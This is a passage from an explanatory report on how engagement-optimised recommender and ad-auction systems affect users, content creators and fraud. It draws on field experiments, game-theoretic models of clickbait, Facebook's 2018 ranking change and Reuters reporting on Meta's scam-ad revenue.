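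Epstein and colleagues did not test this loop experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people over 24 hours. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of unwanted content than a complaint is, because someone who cares deeply about nature may want to read about a politician who plans to drain a wetland.

### Hiding toxic posts

If people engage with posts they would prefer not to see, removing those posts should reduce engagement without making people worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues partly tested this with a browser extension. They recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, and recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid from the treatment group any text that at least three in ten people would probably consider toxic. This lowered the average toxicity of what that group saw by 73%.

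An index of engagement across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Active time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day. People saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, especially social media such as Reddit, so some of them may have been looking for what the extension had removed. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

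By revealed preference, hiding these posts made people worse off, but a person may dislike an insult and still be unable to resist opening the comments to see who answered it. To distinguish enjoyment from curiosity, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for it.

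The researchers also asked how much money people would need to accept a future task of reading similar posts. People seemed to ask for more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. They asked for about the same amount to read a post with swear words as a milder version, and they found the swearing more entertaining. "Toxic" therefore covers some posts that people may prefer to avoid and others that they enjoy, and click counts don't distinguish between them.

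### Switching off personalisation in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run with an Indian video platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The platform, which the paper calls TipTop, stopped using past behaviour to choose posts for 2 million users and showed them randomly selected posts instead. It left the personalised feed unchanged for 6 million others. Nobody had to volunteer, so the sample avoids the usual bias towards people who like taking part in research.

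Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% and the number of posts viewed fell from 247 to 212. Views of toxic posts, which here meant abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority, fell by 27%. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it. But those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because a random feed included posts that the algorithm had not shown them.

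People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed. Anyone who did see a toxic post was 18% more likely to share it than before. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what the feed no longer shows them. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The users who most wanted toxic content cut their use of the platform most, and a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 people found that they spent more time on other apps.

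This is the strongest evidence in this area that an algorithm can give people what they are looking for. It doesn't settle whether they benefit, because Kalra measured viewing and sharing, which either self in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues can produce. Kalra also compared the algorithm with a random feed, which no company would seriously consider. The 35% fall shows that people want some selection, but not that they want selection by predicted engagement. The people targeted by abuse also don't get what they want, even if the people who share it do.

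### Does staying show that people benefit?

Retention looks like a better guide to welfare than clicks, since deciding whether to keep an app seems more deliberate than tapping a headline, but people may also return out of habit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases use tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

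They tested for both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Their earlier use had therefore been partly a habit, built up by using the apps on previous days.

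Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that they couldn't easily override. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. They would have no reason to pay for such a restriction if they wanted every minute they spent on the apps.

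From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of people's use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This estimate is larger than the direct effect of the limits because overuse also builds a habit that leads to more use. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (2026), they report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

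Reducing use brought only modest benefits. People who received the payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The estimated effect of the time limits on well-being was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

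The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos became so common, and its participants had chosen to join, so its results may not apply to other users or to apps today. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective than a button buried in a menu would be. The 31% figure depends on the assumptions of an economic model. It covers social media and browsing as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the overuse comes from engagement ranking.

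People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The usual way to value a service is to find out how much people would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms benefited the students. But a student who leaves alone may miss jokes, plans and gossip that the others share, and the measure counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of the app. When the researchers accounted for this harm to non-users, the estimated effect on welfare became negative. They also found that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

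Invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose a student values a month in which nobody uses Instagram at $0, a month in which everyone uses it at −$20, and a month in which everyone else uses it at −$60. The student would have to be paid $40 a month to quit while everyone else stayed, so the usual method values Instagram at $40. But the student would also pay up to $20 a month for Instagram to disappear. A new feature that made being absent worse, such as moving party invitations into the app, would make the student less likely to leave.

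The experiments with students were about whole platforms, and a platform with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way. They are relevant to ranking because they undermine the inference that people benefit from a platform if they keep using it.

A longer A/B test doesn't fix that step. Suppose the platform in the worked example shows one group videos with a moreishness of 0.8 and a second group videos with a moreishness of 0.9. The second group's sessions are 36% longer, and users in both groups keep coming back for as long as the test runs, although the second group gets only a sixth as much value. Real users differ, so a few would probably quit and retention would fall slightly. But that fall would count only the people who left, so a test that judges a change by retention can miss harm to the people who stay, however long it runs.

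### Why stated preferences can mislead too

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may fail to predict behaviour. Someone can easily ask for more documentaries and then not watch them. People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants.

Even if users answer surveys sincerely, ranking by their answers might make feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. However, few civil posts from opponents were available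 for the new feed, because it drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm.

Personalised recommendations also bring gains that are hard to attribute to compulsion. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of 2 million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles and checked the model's predictions against a randomised experiment. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

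They also compared users who got a Netflix recommendation for a title with average users who did not. Simply showing someone a title accounted for only 7% of the difference in viewing. Existing tastes explained 51%, and the remaining 42% came from recommending titles to the people most likely to be swayed by a recommendation. Titles with a sizeable but specific audience gained the most, as one would expect if the system helps people find things they like. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and they decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

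Evidence on shopping comes closer to measuring benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. They estimated that personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than lists of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. People probably think harder before paying for a sofa than before swiping to the next video, so their shopping choices are a better guide to what they want.

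Users may also gain a great deal from social media, even if they use it too much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost people in the United States about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. But if those estimates measure the value of each person's access while everyone else stays on the platform, part of the measured benefit comes from not being left out.

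## How do content creators respond to the metric?

Most of the comparisons so far use a fixed set of posts and change only which ones people see. Over time, however, people who post for attention or money adapt to the ranking, which changes the posts available to rank.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators' response as a game in which they compete for engagement. In the model, this competition makes quality and clickbait rise together, and average quality can fall when gaming the metric becomes harder.

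### A game between two creators

Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality (q) and how much bait (b) to put into it. As in the earlier example, engagement is q + b. A unit of quality takes one unit of effort. A unit of bait takes γ units, where γ is less than 1, because adding a sensational phrase is less work than checking a fact. The creator spends this effort whether or not anyone sees the post.

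A user then opens the platform. The value of a post to this user is:

value = q − b/t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for bait and α is the value of a post that took no effort. The user won't read a post with a negative value. Among the posts the user would read, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and its creator earns 1.

Suppose there are two creators, t is 1, α is 0 and γ is 0.25. The user accepts a post only if it has at least as much quality as bait. A creator who wants an engagement of 1 could use only quality, at a cost of 1. Half quality and half bait would cost 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and any larger share of bait would drive the user away. The cheapest post at every level of engagement is therefore half quality and half bait. Bait costs less than quality as a way to raise a post's ranking, but a creator who adds more bait must also add quality to keep the user.

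Neither creator can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would add slightly more and win. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each creator picks a level of bait at random between 0 and 0.8 and matches it with an equal level of quality. A post with bait b costs 1.25b and wins with probability b/0.8, which is also 1.25b, so every level in this range has zero expected profit. The platform shows the post that performs better, which on average has 0.53 of both quality and bait, two-thirds of the maximum.

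The table shows the averages for this example under different rankings and costs of bait.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of bait (γ) | Quality seen | Bait seen | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nothing (random) | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

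Under engagement ranking, creators add bait until the post is barely worth reading. Users can end up worse off than under random ranking. For example, if a post made without effort is worth 0.5 to the user instead of 0, the user gets 0.5 under random ranking but only about 0.003 under engagement ranking with γ = 0.25.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between bait and quality in responses from 1,730 Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues had surveyed. They measured bait by how angry a tweet's author seemed to the reader, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was indistinguishable from zero for non-political tweets. This is weak support for the theory, because likes are a form of engagement. The same correlations would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality.

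The prediction also seems to conflict with the evidence that highly engaging posts tend to be worse. This is partly because users in the game can judge a post's value before they consume it, so a creator can't attract them with bait alone. The game therefore fits jokes better than the unverifiable headlines in Cunningham's account of clickbait.

### Why quality can fall when gaming gets harder

In the table, raising the cost of bait from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average quality that users see from 0.67 to 0.44. Winning the user is worth 1 to a creator however much bait costs, so competing creators spend up to that amount, and spending more of it on bait leaves less for quality.

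Immorlica and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that publishing the ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, could raise the quality of what people see because it makes gaming easier. Creators who don't know the formula have to spend effort working it out.

The extra quality doesn't help users in this example, because it comes with an equal amount of extra bait and the post's value stays at zero. The result depends on bait remaining easier to produce than quality. If γ rose above 1, the creators in the example would stop using bait, and quality would return to 0.67. So making gaming slightly harder can lower quality, but making it much harder can restore it. The theorem is not an argument against spam filters, because a platform that could detect bait and leave it out of the ranking score would be in the "Quality" row of the table.

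### When engagement rewards pay for quality

Creators of good work also want an audience, and engagement ranking can give them one. If the platform in the example ranked at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort. Engagement ranking leads them to produce some quality at every cost of bait in the table.

If bait takes no effort to make and all users tolerate it equally, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality. Neither creator then gains an advantage from bait, so they compete by putting all their effort into the quality that makes the bait acceptable to users.

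This no longer holds when users differ a lot in their tolerance for bait. A post with enough bait to win the most tolerant users repels the others, so each creator has to aim at one group. With five well-separated groups of equal size, a creator can expect to win only about a fifth of the users, and so will spend only about a fifth as much. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N groups in which average quality is at most 1/N, even though bait is free. For five groups that limit is 0.2, compared with an average quality of 0.67 under quality ranking.

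With enough groups of users, engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than quality ranking would. It picks the most engaging post available, but it leads creators to supply worse posts. A platform that cares only about engagement might then do better to rank by quality, if it could measure quality. When all users are alike, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

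Creators also respond when a platform rewards quality directly. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied two Facebook updates, in December 2013 and August 2014, that gave informative posts from news publishers more exposure. They compared what German newspapers posted on Facebook with what the same newspapers printed, to allow for changes in the news itself. The updates increased the amount of substantive political news on Facebook by about 30%. This is good evidence that publishers adapt to the ranking, but because these updates were designed to favour quality, it doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone would have had the same effect.

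### Why slow learning discourages effort

A platform that takes too long to reward high-quality content can discourage creators from producing it, even if the platform measures quality perfectly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for versions of Hedge and EXP3, two standard online-learning algorithms, which update their choices as feedback arrives.

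In their model, producers make new content in every round. The platform has to choose whom to recommend before it knows how good the new content is, so it relies on the producers' past work. The Hedge algorithm adds up the value of everything a producer has made so far, multiplies the total by a learning rate η, and gives the producer a weight that grows exponentially with the result. Producers with larger weights are more likely to be recommended. EXP3 works the same way but gets feedback only on the content it recommended, so it has to estimate the value of the rest.

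The learning rate, η, determines how much one piece of content changes later recommendations. In a typical schedule, η shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number. This works well if the quality of the content doesn't depend on the algorithm. But once η is small, a producer's next video barely affects their future audience, and producers who know this have little reason to work on it.

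For example, suppose that content made with effort p costs the producer p², and that the producer values each round at 90% of the one before. Effort p raises the chance of a recommendation in any later round by at most ηp. The later rounds are worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 in total, so the producer gains at most 9ηp. The effort is worthwhile only if p² is no more than 9ηp, so p can't exceed 9η. If η is 1/√t in round t, this ceiling is 0.9 in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000.

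Hu and colleagues propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any producer whose content falls below a quality threshold. A producer who makes one bad video would then lose their whole future audience instead of a tiny part of it. With ten producers and the same production costs as before, the highest threshold that works is just under 0.3. Content at 0.3 costs 0.09 to produce, which is 90% of the tenth of the audience that a producer can expect in the next round. Above that threshold, producers would rather save the effort and accept removal.

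With 1,000 producers, each can expect only a thousandth of the audience, and the threshold falls to about 0.03. Hu and colleagues also describe an algorithm that avoids this problem by setting a separate standard for each producer, which lets them specialise in different groups of users.

These remedies require the platform to observe the quality of all content, including what it didn't recommend. A real platform would have only noisy measurements, and a permanent ban for one low score would sometimes punish good work. Hu and colleagues don't expect platforms to use exactly these algorithms. A real recommender can often predict something about a new video from its title, images and sound, so it could reward effort sooner than in the model.

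### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known example of creators responding to a ranking change began in January 2018, when Facebook said it would make its feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions".

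Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook had a commercial motive as well as the public one, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. It then adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a significant comment earned the same 30 points whether the commenter was congratulating a friend or insulting another commenter.

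The change achieved much of what Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed. Tests in August 2018 found that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had become worse.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive content. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people" say, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

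Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works".

The people making these complaints have reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own insults. But an independent analysis of Polish parties' posts, included in a Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), supported part of their account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to receive many shares after 2018, whereas a mixture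 of positive and negative posts had done well before.

But the parties' own behaviour only partly fitted this account. Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, seems to have become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, well before the ranking changed. Its main rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, and much of the abuse appeared elsewhere.

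Evidence from the United States is also suggestive. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that local Republican parties received twice as many shares as local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. They say Facebook's new ranking may have been responsible. Nieman Lab reported data from the analytics company NewsWhip showing that, about 14 months after the change, articles on abortion, religion and guns were prominent and angry reactions dominated many pages, but it noted that such content might have risen anyway.

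Facebook gradually reduced the weight on the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020. In spring 2020 it also stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to get through chains of reshares. When staff proposed extending this change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

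### Copied posts, ad farms and AI-generated content

In the game, creators have to invest in quality. On a real platform, they can often copy a post that has already done well, which avoids both the investment and the risk that nobody will like the post.

An internal Facebook report from October 2019 found that groups in Eastern Europe were using this strategy to run the platform's most popular pages for Christian and Black American audiences. Most of the groups were based in Kosovo and Macedonia, according to Sydney Business Insights. The Conversation's *Facebook’s algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* reports that the pages reached 140 million people in the United States each month, 75% of whom followed none of the pages. The recommender system had put the posts in their feeds because similar content had attracted likes, comments and shares.

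Facebook replied that it had acted aggressively against such groups. But MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the report, found five of the pages still active in 2021, according to Evangelical Focus' *Eastern European trolls controlled large US Christian Facebook pages*.

Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, give a smaller figure for a related problem, coordinated networks that used false identities for political or financial purposes. During the 2020 elections, these networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active adult users in the United States, and 3 million on Instagram. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which covers a different period and a different kind of operation.

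Many producers of low-quality content want advertising revenue and have no political aims. An ad farm is a website that exists mainly to show adverts and attracts visitors with clickbait on social media. To use invented figures, if an ad farm earns $5 per 1,000 visits and an article costs $5 to write, the article breaks even at 1,000 visits. Readers' disappointment matters little to the owner, who has already been paid for the visit and can put the next article on a new site. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed FYI*, wrote that Facebook had spent the previous year trying to destroy the economic incentives for spammers to produce clickbait and fake news.

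Generative AI changes this calculation by making content much cheaper. If an article costs five cents instead of $5, it breaks even after ten visits. The owner can publish a hundred for what one used to cost and leave the ranking algorithm to find the few that spread. The same applies to videos on platforms that share advertising revenue with creators. Posts can now be profitable even if almost nobody wants them. A low production cost doesn't imply that a post is bad, however, because AI also makes good work cheaper.

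The game gives some idea of what happens when many more creators enter. With two creators and γ at 0.25, the average quality is 0.40 across all posts and 0.53 across the posts that users see. With 100 creators, most expect to lose and put in almost no effort, so the average across all posts falls to 0.008. Users see few of these low-effort posts, so the average quality of what they see falls only to 0.40.

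That protection depends on the platform knowing how engaging each post will be. The platform often has to show a new post to some users to find out, so having many new posts takes up more of users' attention. The calculation also assumes that users can recognise bait, which is harder when a machine can make a false story look like careful reporting.

### Experiments on creators

Several platforms have tested how creators respond to attention. In September 2021, Twitter chose about 1.6 million users at random and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16, leaving the scores of another 3.2 million users' tweets unchanged. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports that over two weeks the boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. The median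 was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority.

In the following two weeks, the boosted users spent six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of about 1%. They also posted more and engaged more with other people's tweets. Dividing the extra time by the extra engagement they received gives about 0.8 seconds for each like, retweet or reply. The researchers' preferred method, which allows the response to vary between people, gives an average of 8.4 seconds, and more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. The estimate depends heavily on the method, but both methods suggest a typical user responds weakly.

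*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more. When the researchers split producers by a characteristic that predicted their response, the more responsive group posted about 1.5% more, while the other group's posting barely changed. Facebook then added a model to its ranking that favours producers who post more when they get more attention.

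Recommending popular creators can also discourage other users from uploading. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, tested this on a large video platform for eight days in January 2021. They stopped recommending a random 15% of the most popular creators to one group of users. These users watched 1.34% less video but uploaded 2.71% more of their own. Their videos didn't become more popular, so they probably uploaded more because seeing fewer popular creators made the competition look less daunting. A team that judged the change only by watch time would have rejected it despite the extra uploads.

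These effects are far smaller than the shift the Polish party reported, partly because most people on social media don't post for a living. The incentive in the experiments was also different. Twitter and Facebook gave extra exposure to everything a chosen person posted, so that person had no more reason to write an angry post than a kind one. In 2018, Facebook instead changed which posts got exposure, so a publisher could gain by changing what it made.

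To measure how creators respond to a metric, a platform would have to apply different ranking formulas to different creators for long enough that they noticed what worked. An ordinary A/B test assigns formulas to viewers. Both groups see posts from the same pool, so any change in what creators make affects both groups and doesn't show up in the comparison.

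## Why can maximising revenue reward fraud?

Advertisers also compete for users' attention, but they pay for it directly. Ads reach a feed through automatic auctions, which the highest bidder doesn't always win. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, an advertiser chooses a goal, such as getting people to install an app, and the amount it will pay for each result. Meta then estimates how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, and uses both numbers to calculate an "effective bid". In its simplest form:

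ad score = bid per result × predicted probability of the result

This looks like one term of the ranking score for posts, except that the advertiser sets the weight. Including the probability keeps feeds from filling up with ads from companies that offer a lot for a sale but rarely make one. Meta also counts the ad's quality, which it judges partly by users' feedback, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

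### How a scam can outbid an honest shop

Suppose a shop makes $20 profit on each garden chair, and one in 200 people who see its ad buys one. The shop can afford to pay up to $20 × 0.005, or $0.10, per view. A fraudster advertises a fake investment, takes $400 from each victim and delivers nothing. Only one viewer in 2,000 falls for it, but the fraudster can still afford $400 × 0.0005, or $0.20 per view. The fraudster therefore outbids the shop in the ad auction, even though viewers are ten times as likely to respond to the chair ad.

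The fraudster can bid more because they keep almost everything the victim pays, while the shop spends most of the price on making the chair. Honest companies have some advantages too, because their customers may come back and they don't have to replace accounts that the platform has closed. An honest mortgage lender might outbid both the fraudster and the shop. The auction favours whoever earns most per view, whether the money comes from satisfied customers or from victims.

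In a second-price auction, the winner pays only as much as it needs to beat the runner-up. If the scam outbids a chair ad worth $0.10 per view and a lamp ad worth $0.08, it wins and pays $0.10. If the platform bans the scam, the chair ad wins and pays $0.08, so the platform loses a fifth of its revenue from this space. The scam costs its victims an average of $0.20 per view, but that loss doesn't appear in the platform's accounts.

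### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Meta has tried to reduce scams by charging suspected scammers more to advertise. Reuters revealed this in November and December 2025 in a series of articles about the company's internal documents. The series, which helped Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham win a Pulitzer Prize, is available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes website. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach to fraud.

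In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which made advertisers pay more to win an auction if its software flagged them as possible fraudsters but not with enough certainty to ban them. In the example, the platform could do this by multiplying the scam's score by a number below 1.

| Multiplier | Scam's score | Winner | Winner pays per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.20 | Scam | $0.10 |
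| 0.6 | 0.12 | Scam | $0.17 |
| 0.51 | 0.102 | Scam | $0.196 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | Chair | $0.09 |
| 0 (ban) | 0 | Chair | $0.08 |

At a multiplier of 0.6, the scam still wins, but the fraudster has to pay $0.10/0.6, or about $0.17, to beat the chair ad. The platform shows the same scam to the same people and earns two-thirds more. The scam loses only if the multiplier is below 0.5, and the platform earns most just above that point.

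The same penalty would have different effects in different auctions, because the scam's competitors vary. Suppose the scam faces one honest ad each time, and the honest ad's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $0.20. Without a penalty, the scam always wins and pays an average of $0.10. With a multiplier of 0.6, it wins only 60% of the time, still paying $0.10 on average. In the other auctions, the honest ad wins and pays $0.12, the price needed to beat the scam's score. People see 40% fewer scams, and the platform's average revenue per auction rises to $0.108. With a multiplier of 0.3, people see 70% fewer scams than with no penalty, and revenue falls to $0.072.

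So a penalty can reduce fraud whether revenue goes up or down. Stone said Meta wanted to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in its tests scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. If that is right, Meta didn't choose the penalty that would earn it the most. Reuters noted that higher prices for the remaining scam ads would offset some of the lost revenue.

### Why people who click on scams see more of them

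According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to users' interests. If someone has clicked on an ad for a fake investment before, the system might raise the predicted chance that they will fall for another from one in 2,000 to one in 500. In the ad score formula, the scam is then worth $400 × 0.002, or $0.80, for this person. Even with a multiplier of 0.6 it scores 0.48, almost five times as much as the chair ad. The platform would need a multiplier below 0.125 for the scam to lose. A uniform penalty therefore gives the least protection to the people most likely to become victims.

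Software can also make a scam more persuasive. As a test, Horwitz placed ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten AI-generated variants. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income. Meta recommended approving all the variants so its system could test them and spend the budget on the most successful.

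Horwitz declined and ran the original ads, which reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries. This was a single small test, and Horwitz bought the ads through agencies whose accounts had extra protection from automatic removal. But it illustrates how a tool built to improve any ad can improve a fraudulent one, raising the scam's score in proportion to the response it gets.

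### How much money did Meta make from scams?

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that Meta later found the true figure was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He declined to give a new figure. The estimate also covered ads for illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it does not measure fraud alone.

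According to another document, from December 2024, users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. These ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, or around 4% of Meta's revenue. These figures imply that Meta earned about $1.30 for every 1,000 times it showed one, so real prices are far lower than those in the example.

Researchers outside the company have found a smaller share of deceptive ads. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) collected the ads that a group of Facebook users saw between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers and their assistants classified 32,587 of these by hand, visiting advertisers' websites and checking reviews where necessary. They classed 1.8% as deceptive and another 3.9% as clickbait. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meta's projection, because they are shares of ads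 rather than revenue and come from an earlier period.

Participants disliked 49% of the deceptive ads they rated, compared with 29% of ordinary ones. Users' reactions can therefore help detect some fraud, but a quality score that relied on them would miss many scams, especially since a victim may not realise they were defrauded until long after clicking.

### What enforcement costs

Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If the estimates are accurate, 90 out of 100 advertisers scored at 90% are fraudsters, and this rule bans none of them. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone, but it makes less sense if the company counts the victims' losses.

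Other rules were also lenient. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

According to a Meta document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. This included revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, though the manager in charge had written of "specific revenue guardrails". Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it thought carried a higher legal risk, so if the limit was enforced, the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue.

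According to the November 2024 document with the $3.5 billion figure, this income almost certainly exceeded the likely cost of fines, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Stone said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

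The clearest evidence that enforcement works comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can use its platforms to advertise only to people abroad. Their ads brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, about 19% of it from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team reduced that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, according to a document that mentions an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

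Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had brought in $28 million the previous month from Chinese ads that broke the rules. More than 75% of the spending came through accounts with special protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

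### Is the auction to blame, or weak enforcement?

The available evidence can't show how much of the fraud comes from optimisation and how much from weak enforcement. To separate the two effects, Meta would have to use predicted responses to choose ads for one group of users but not for another, keep the advertisers and rules the same for both, and compare how much each group lost to scams.

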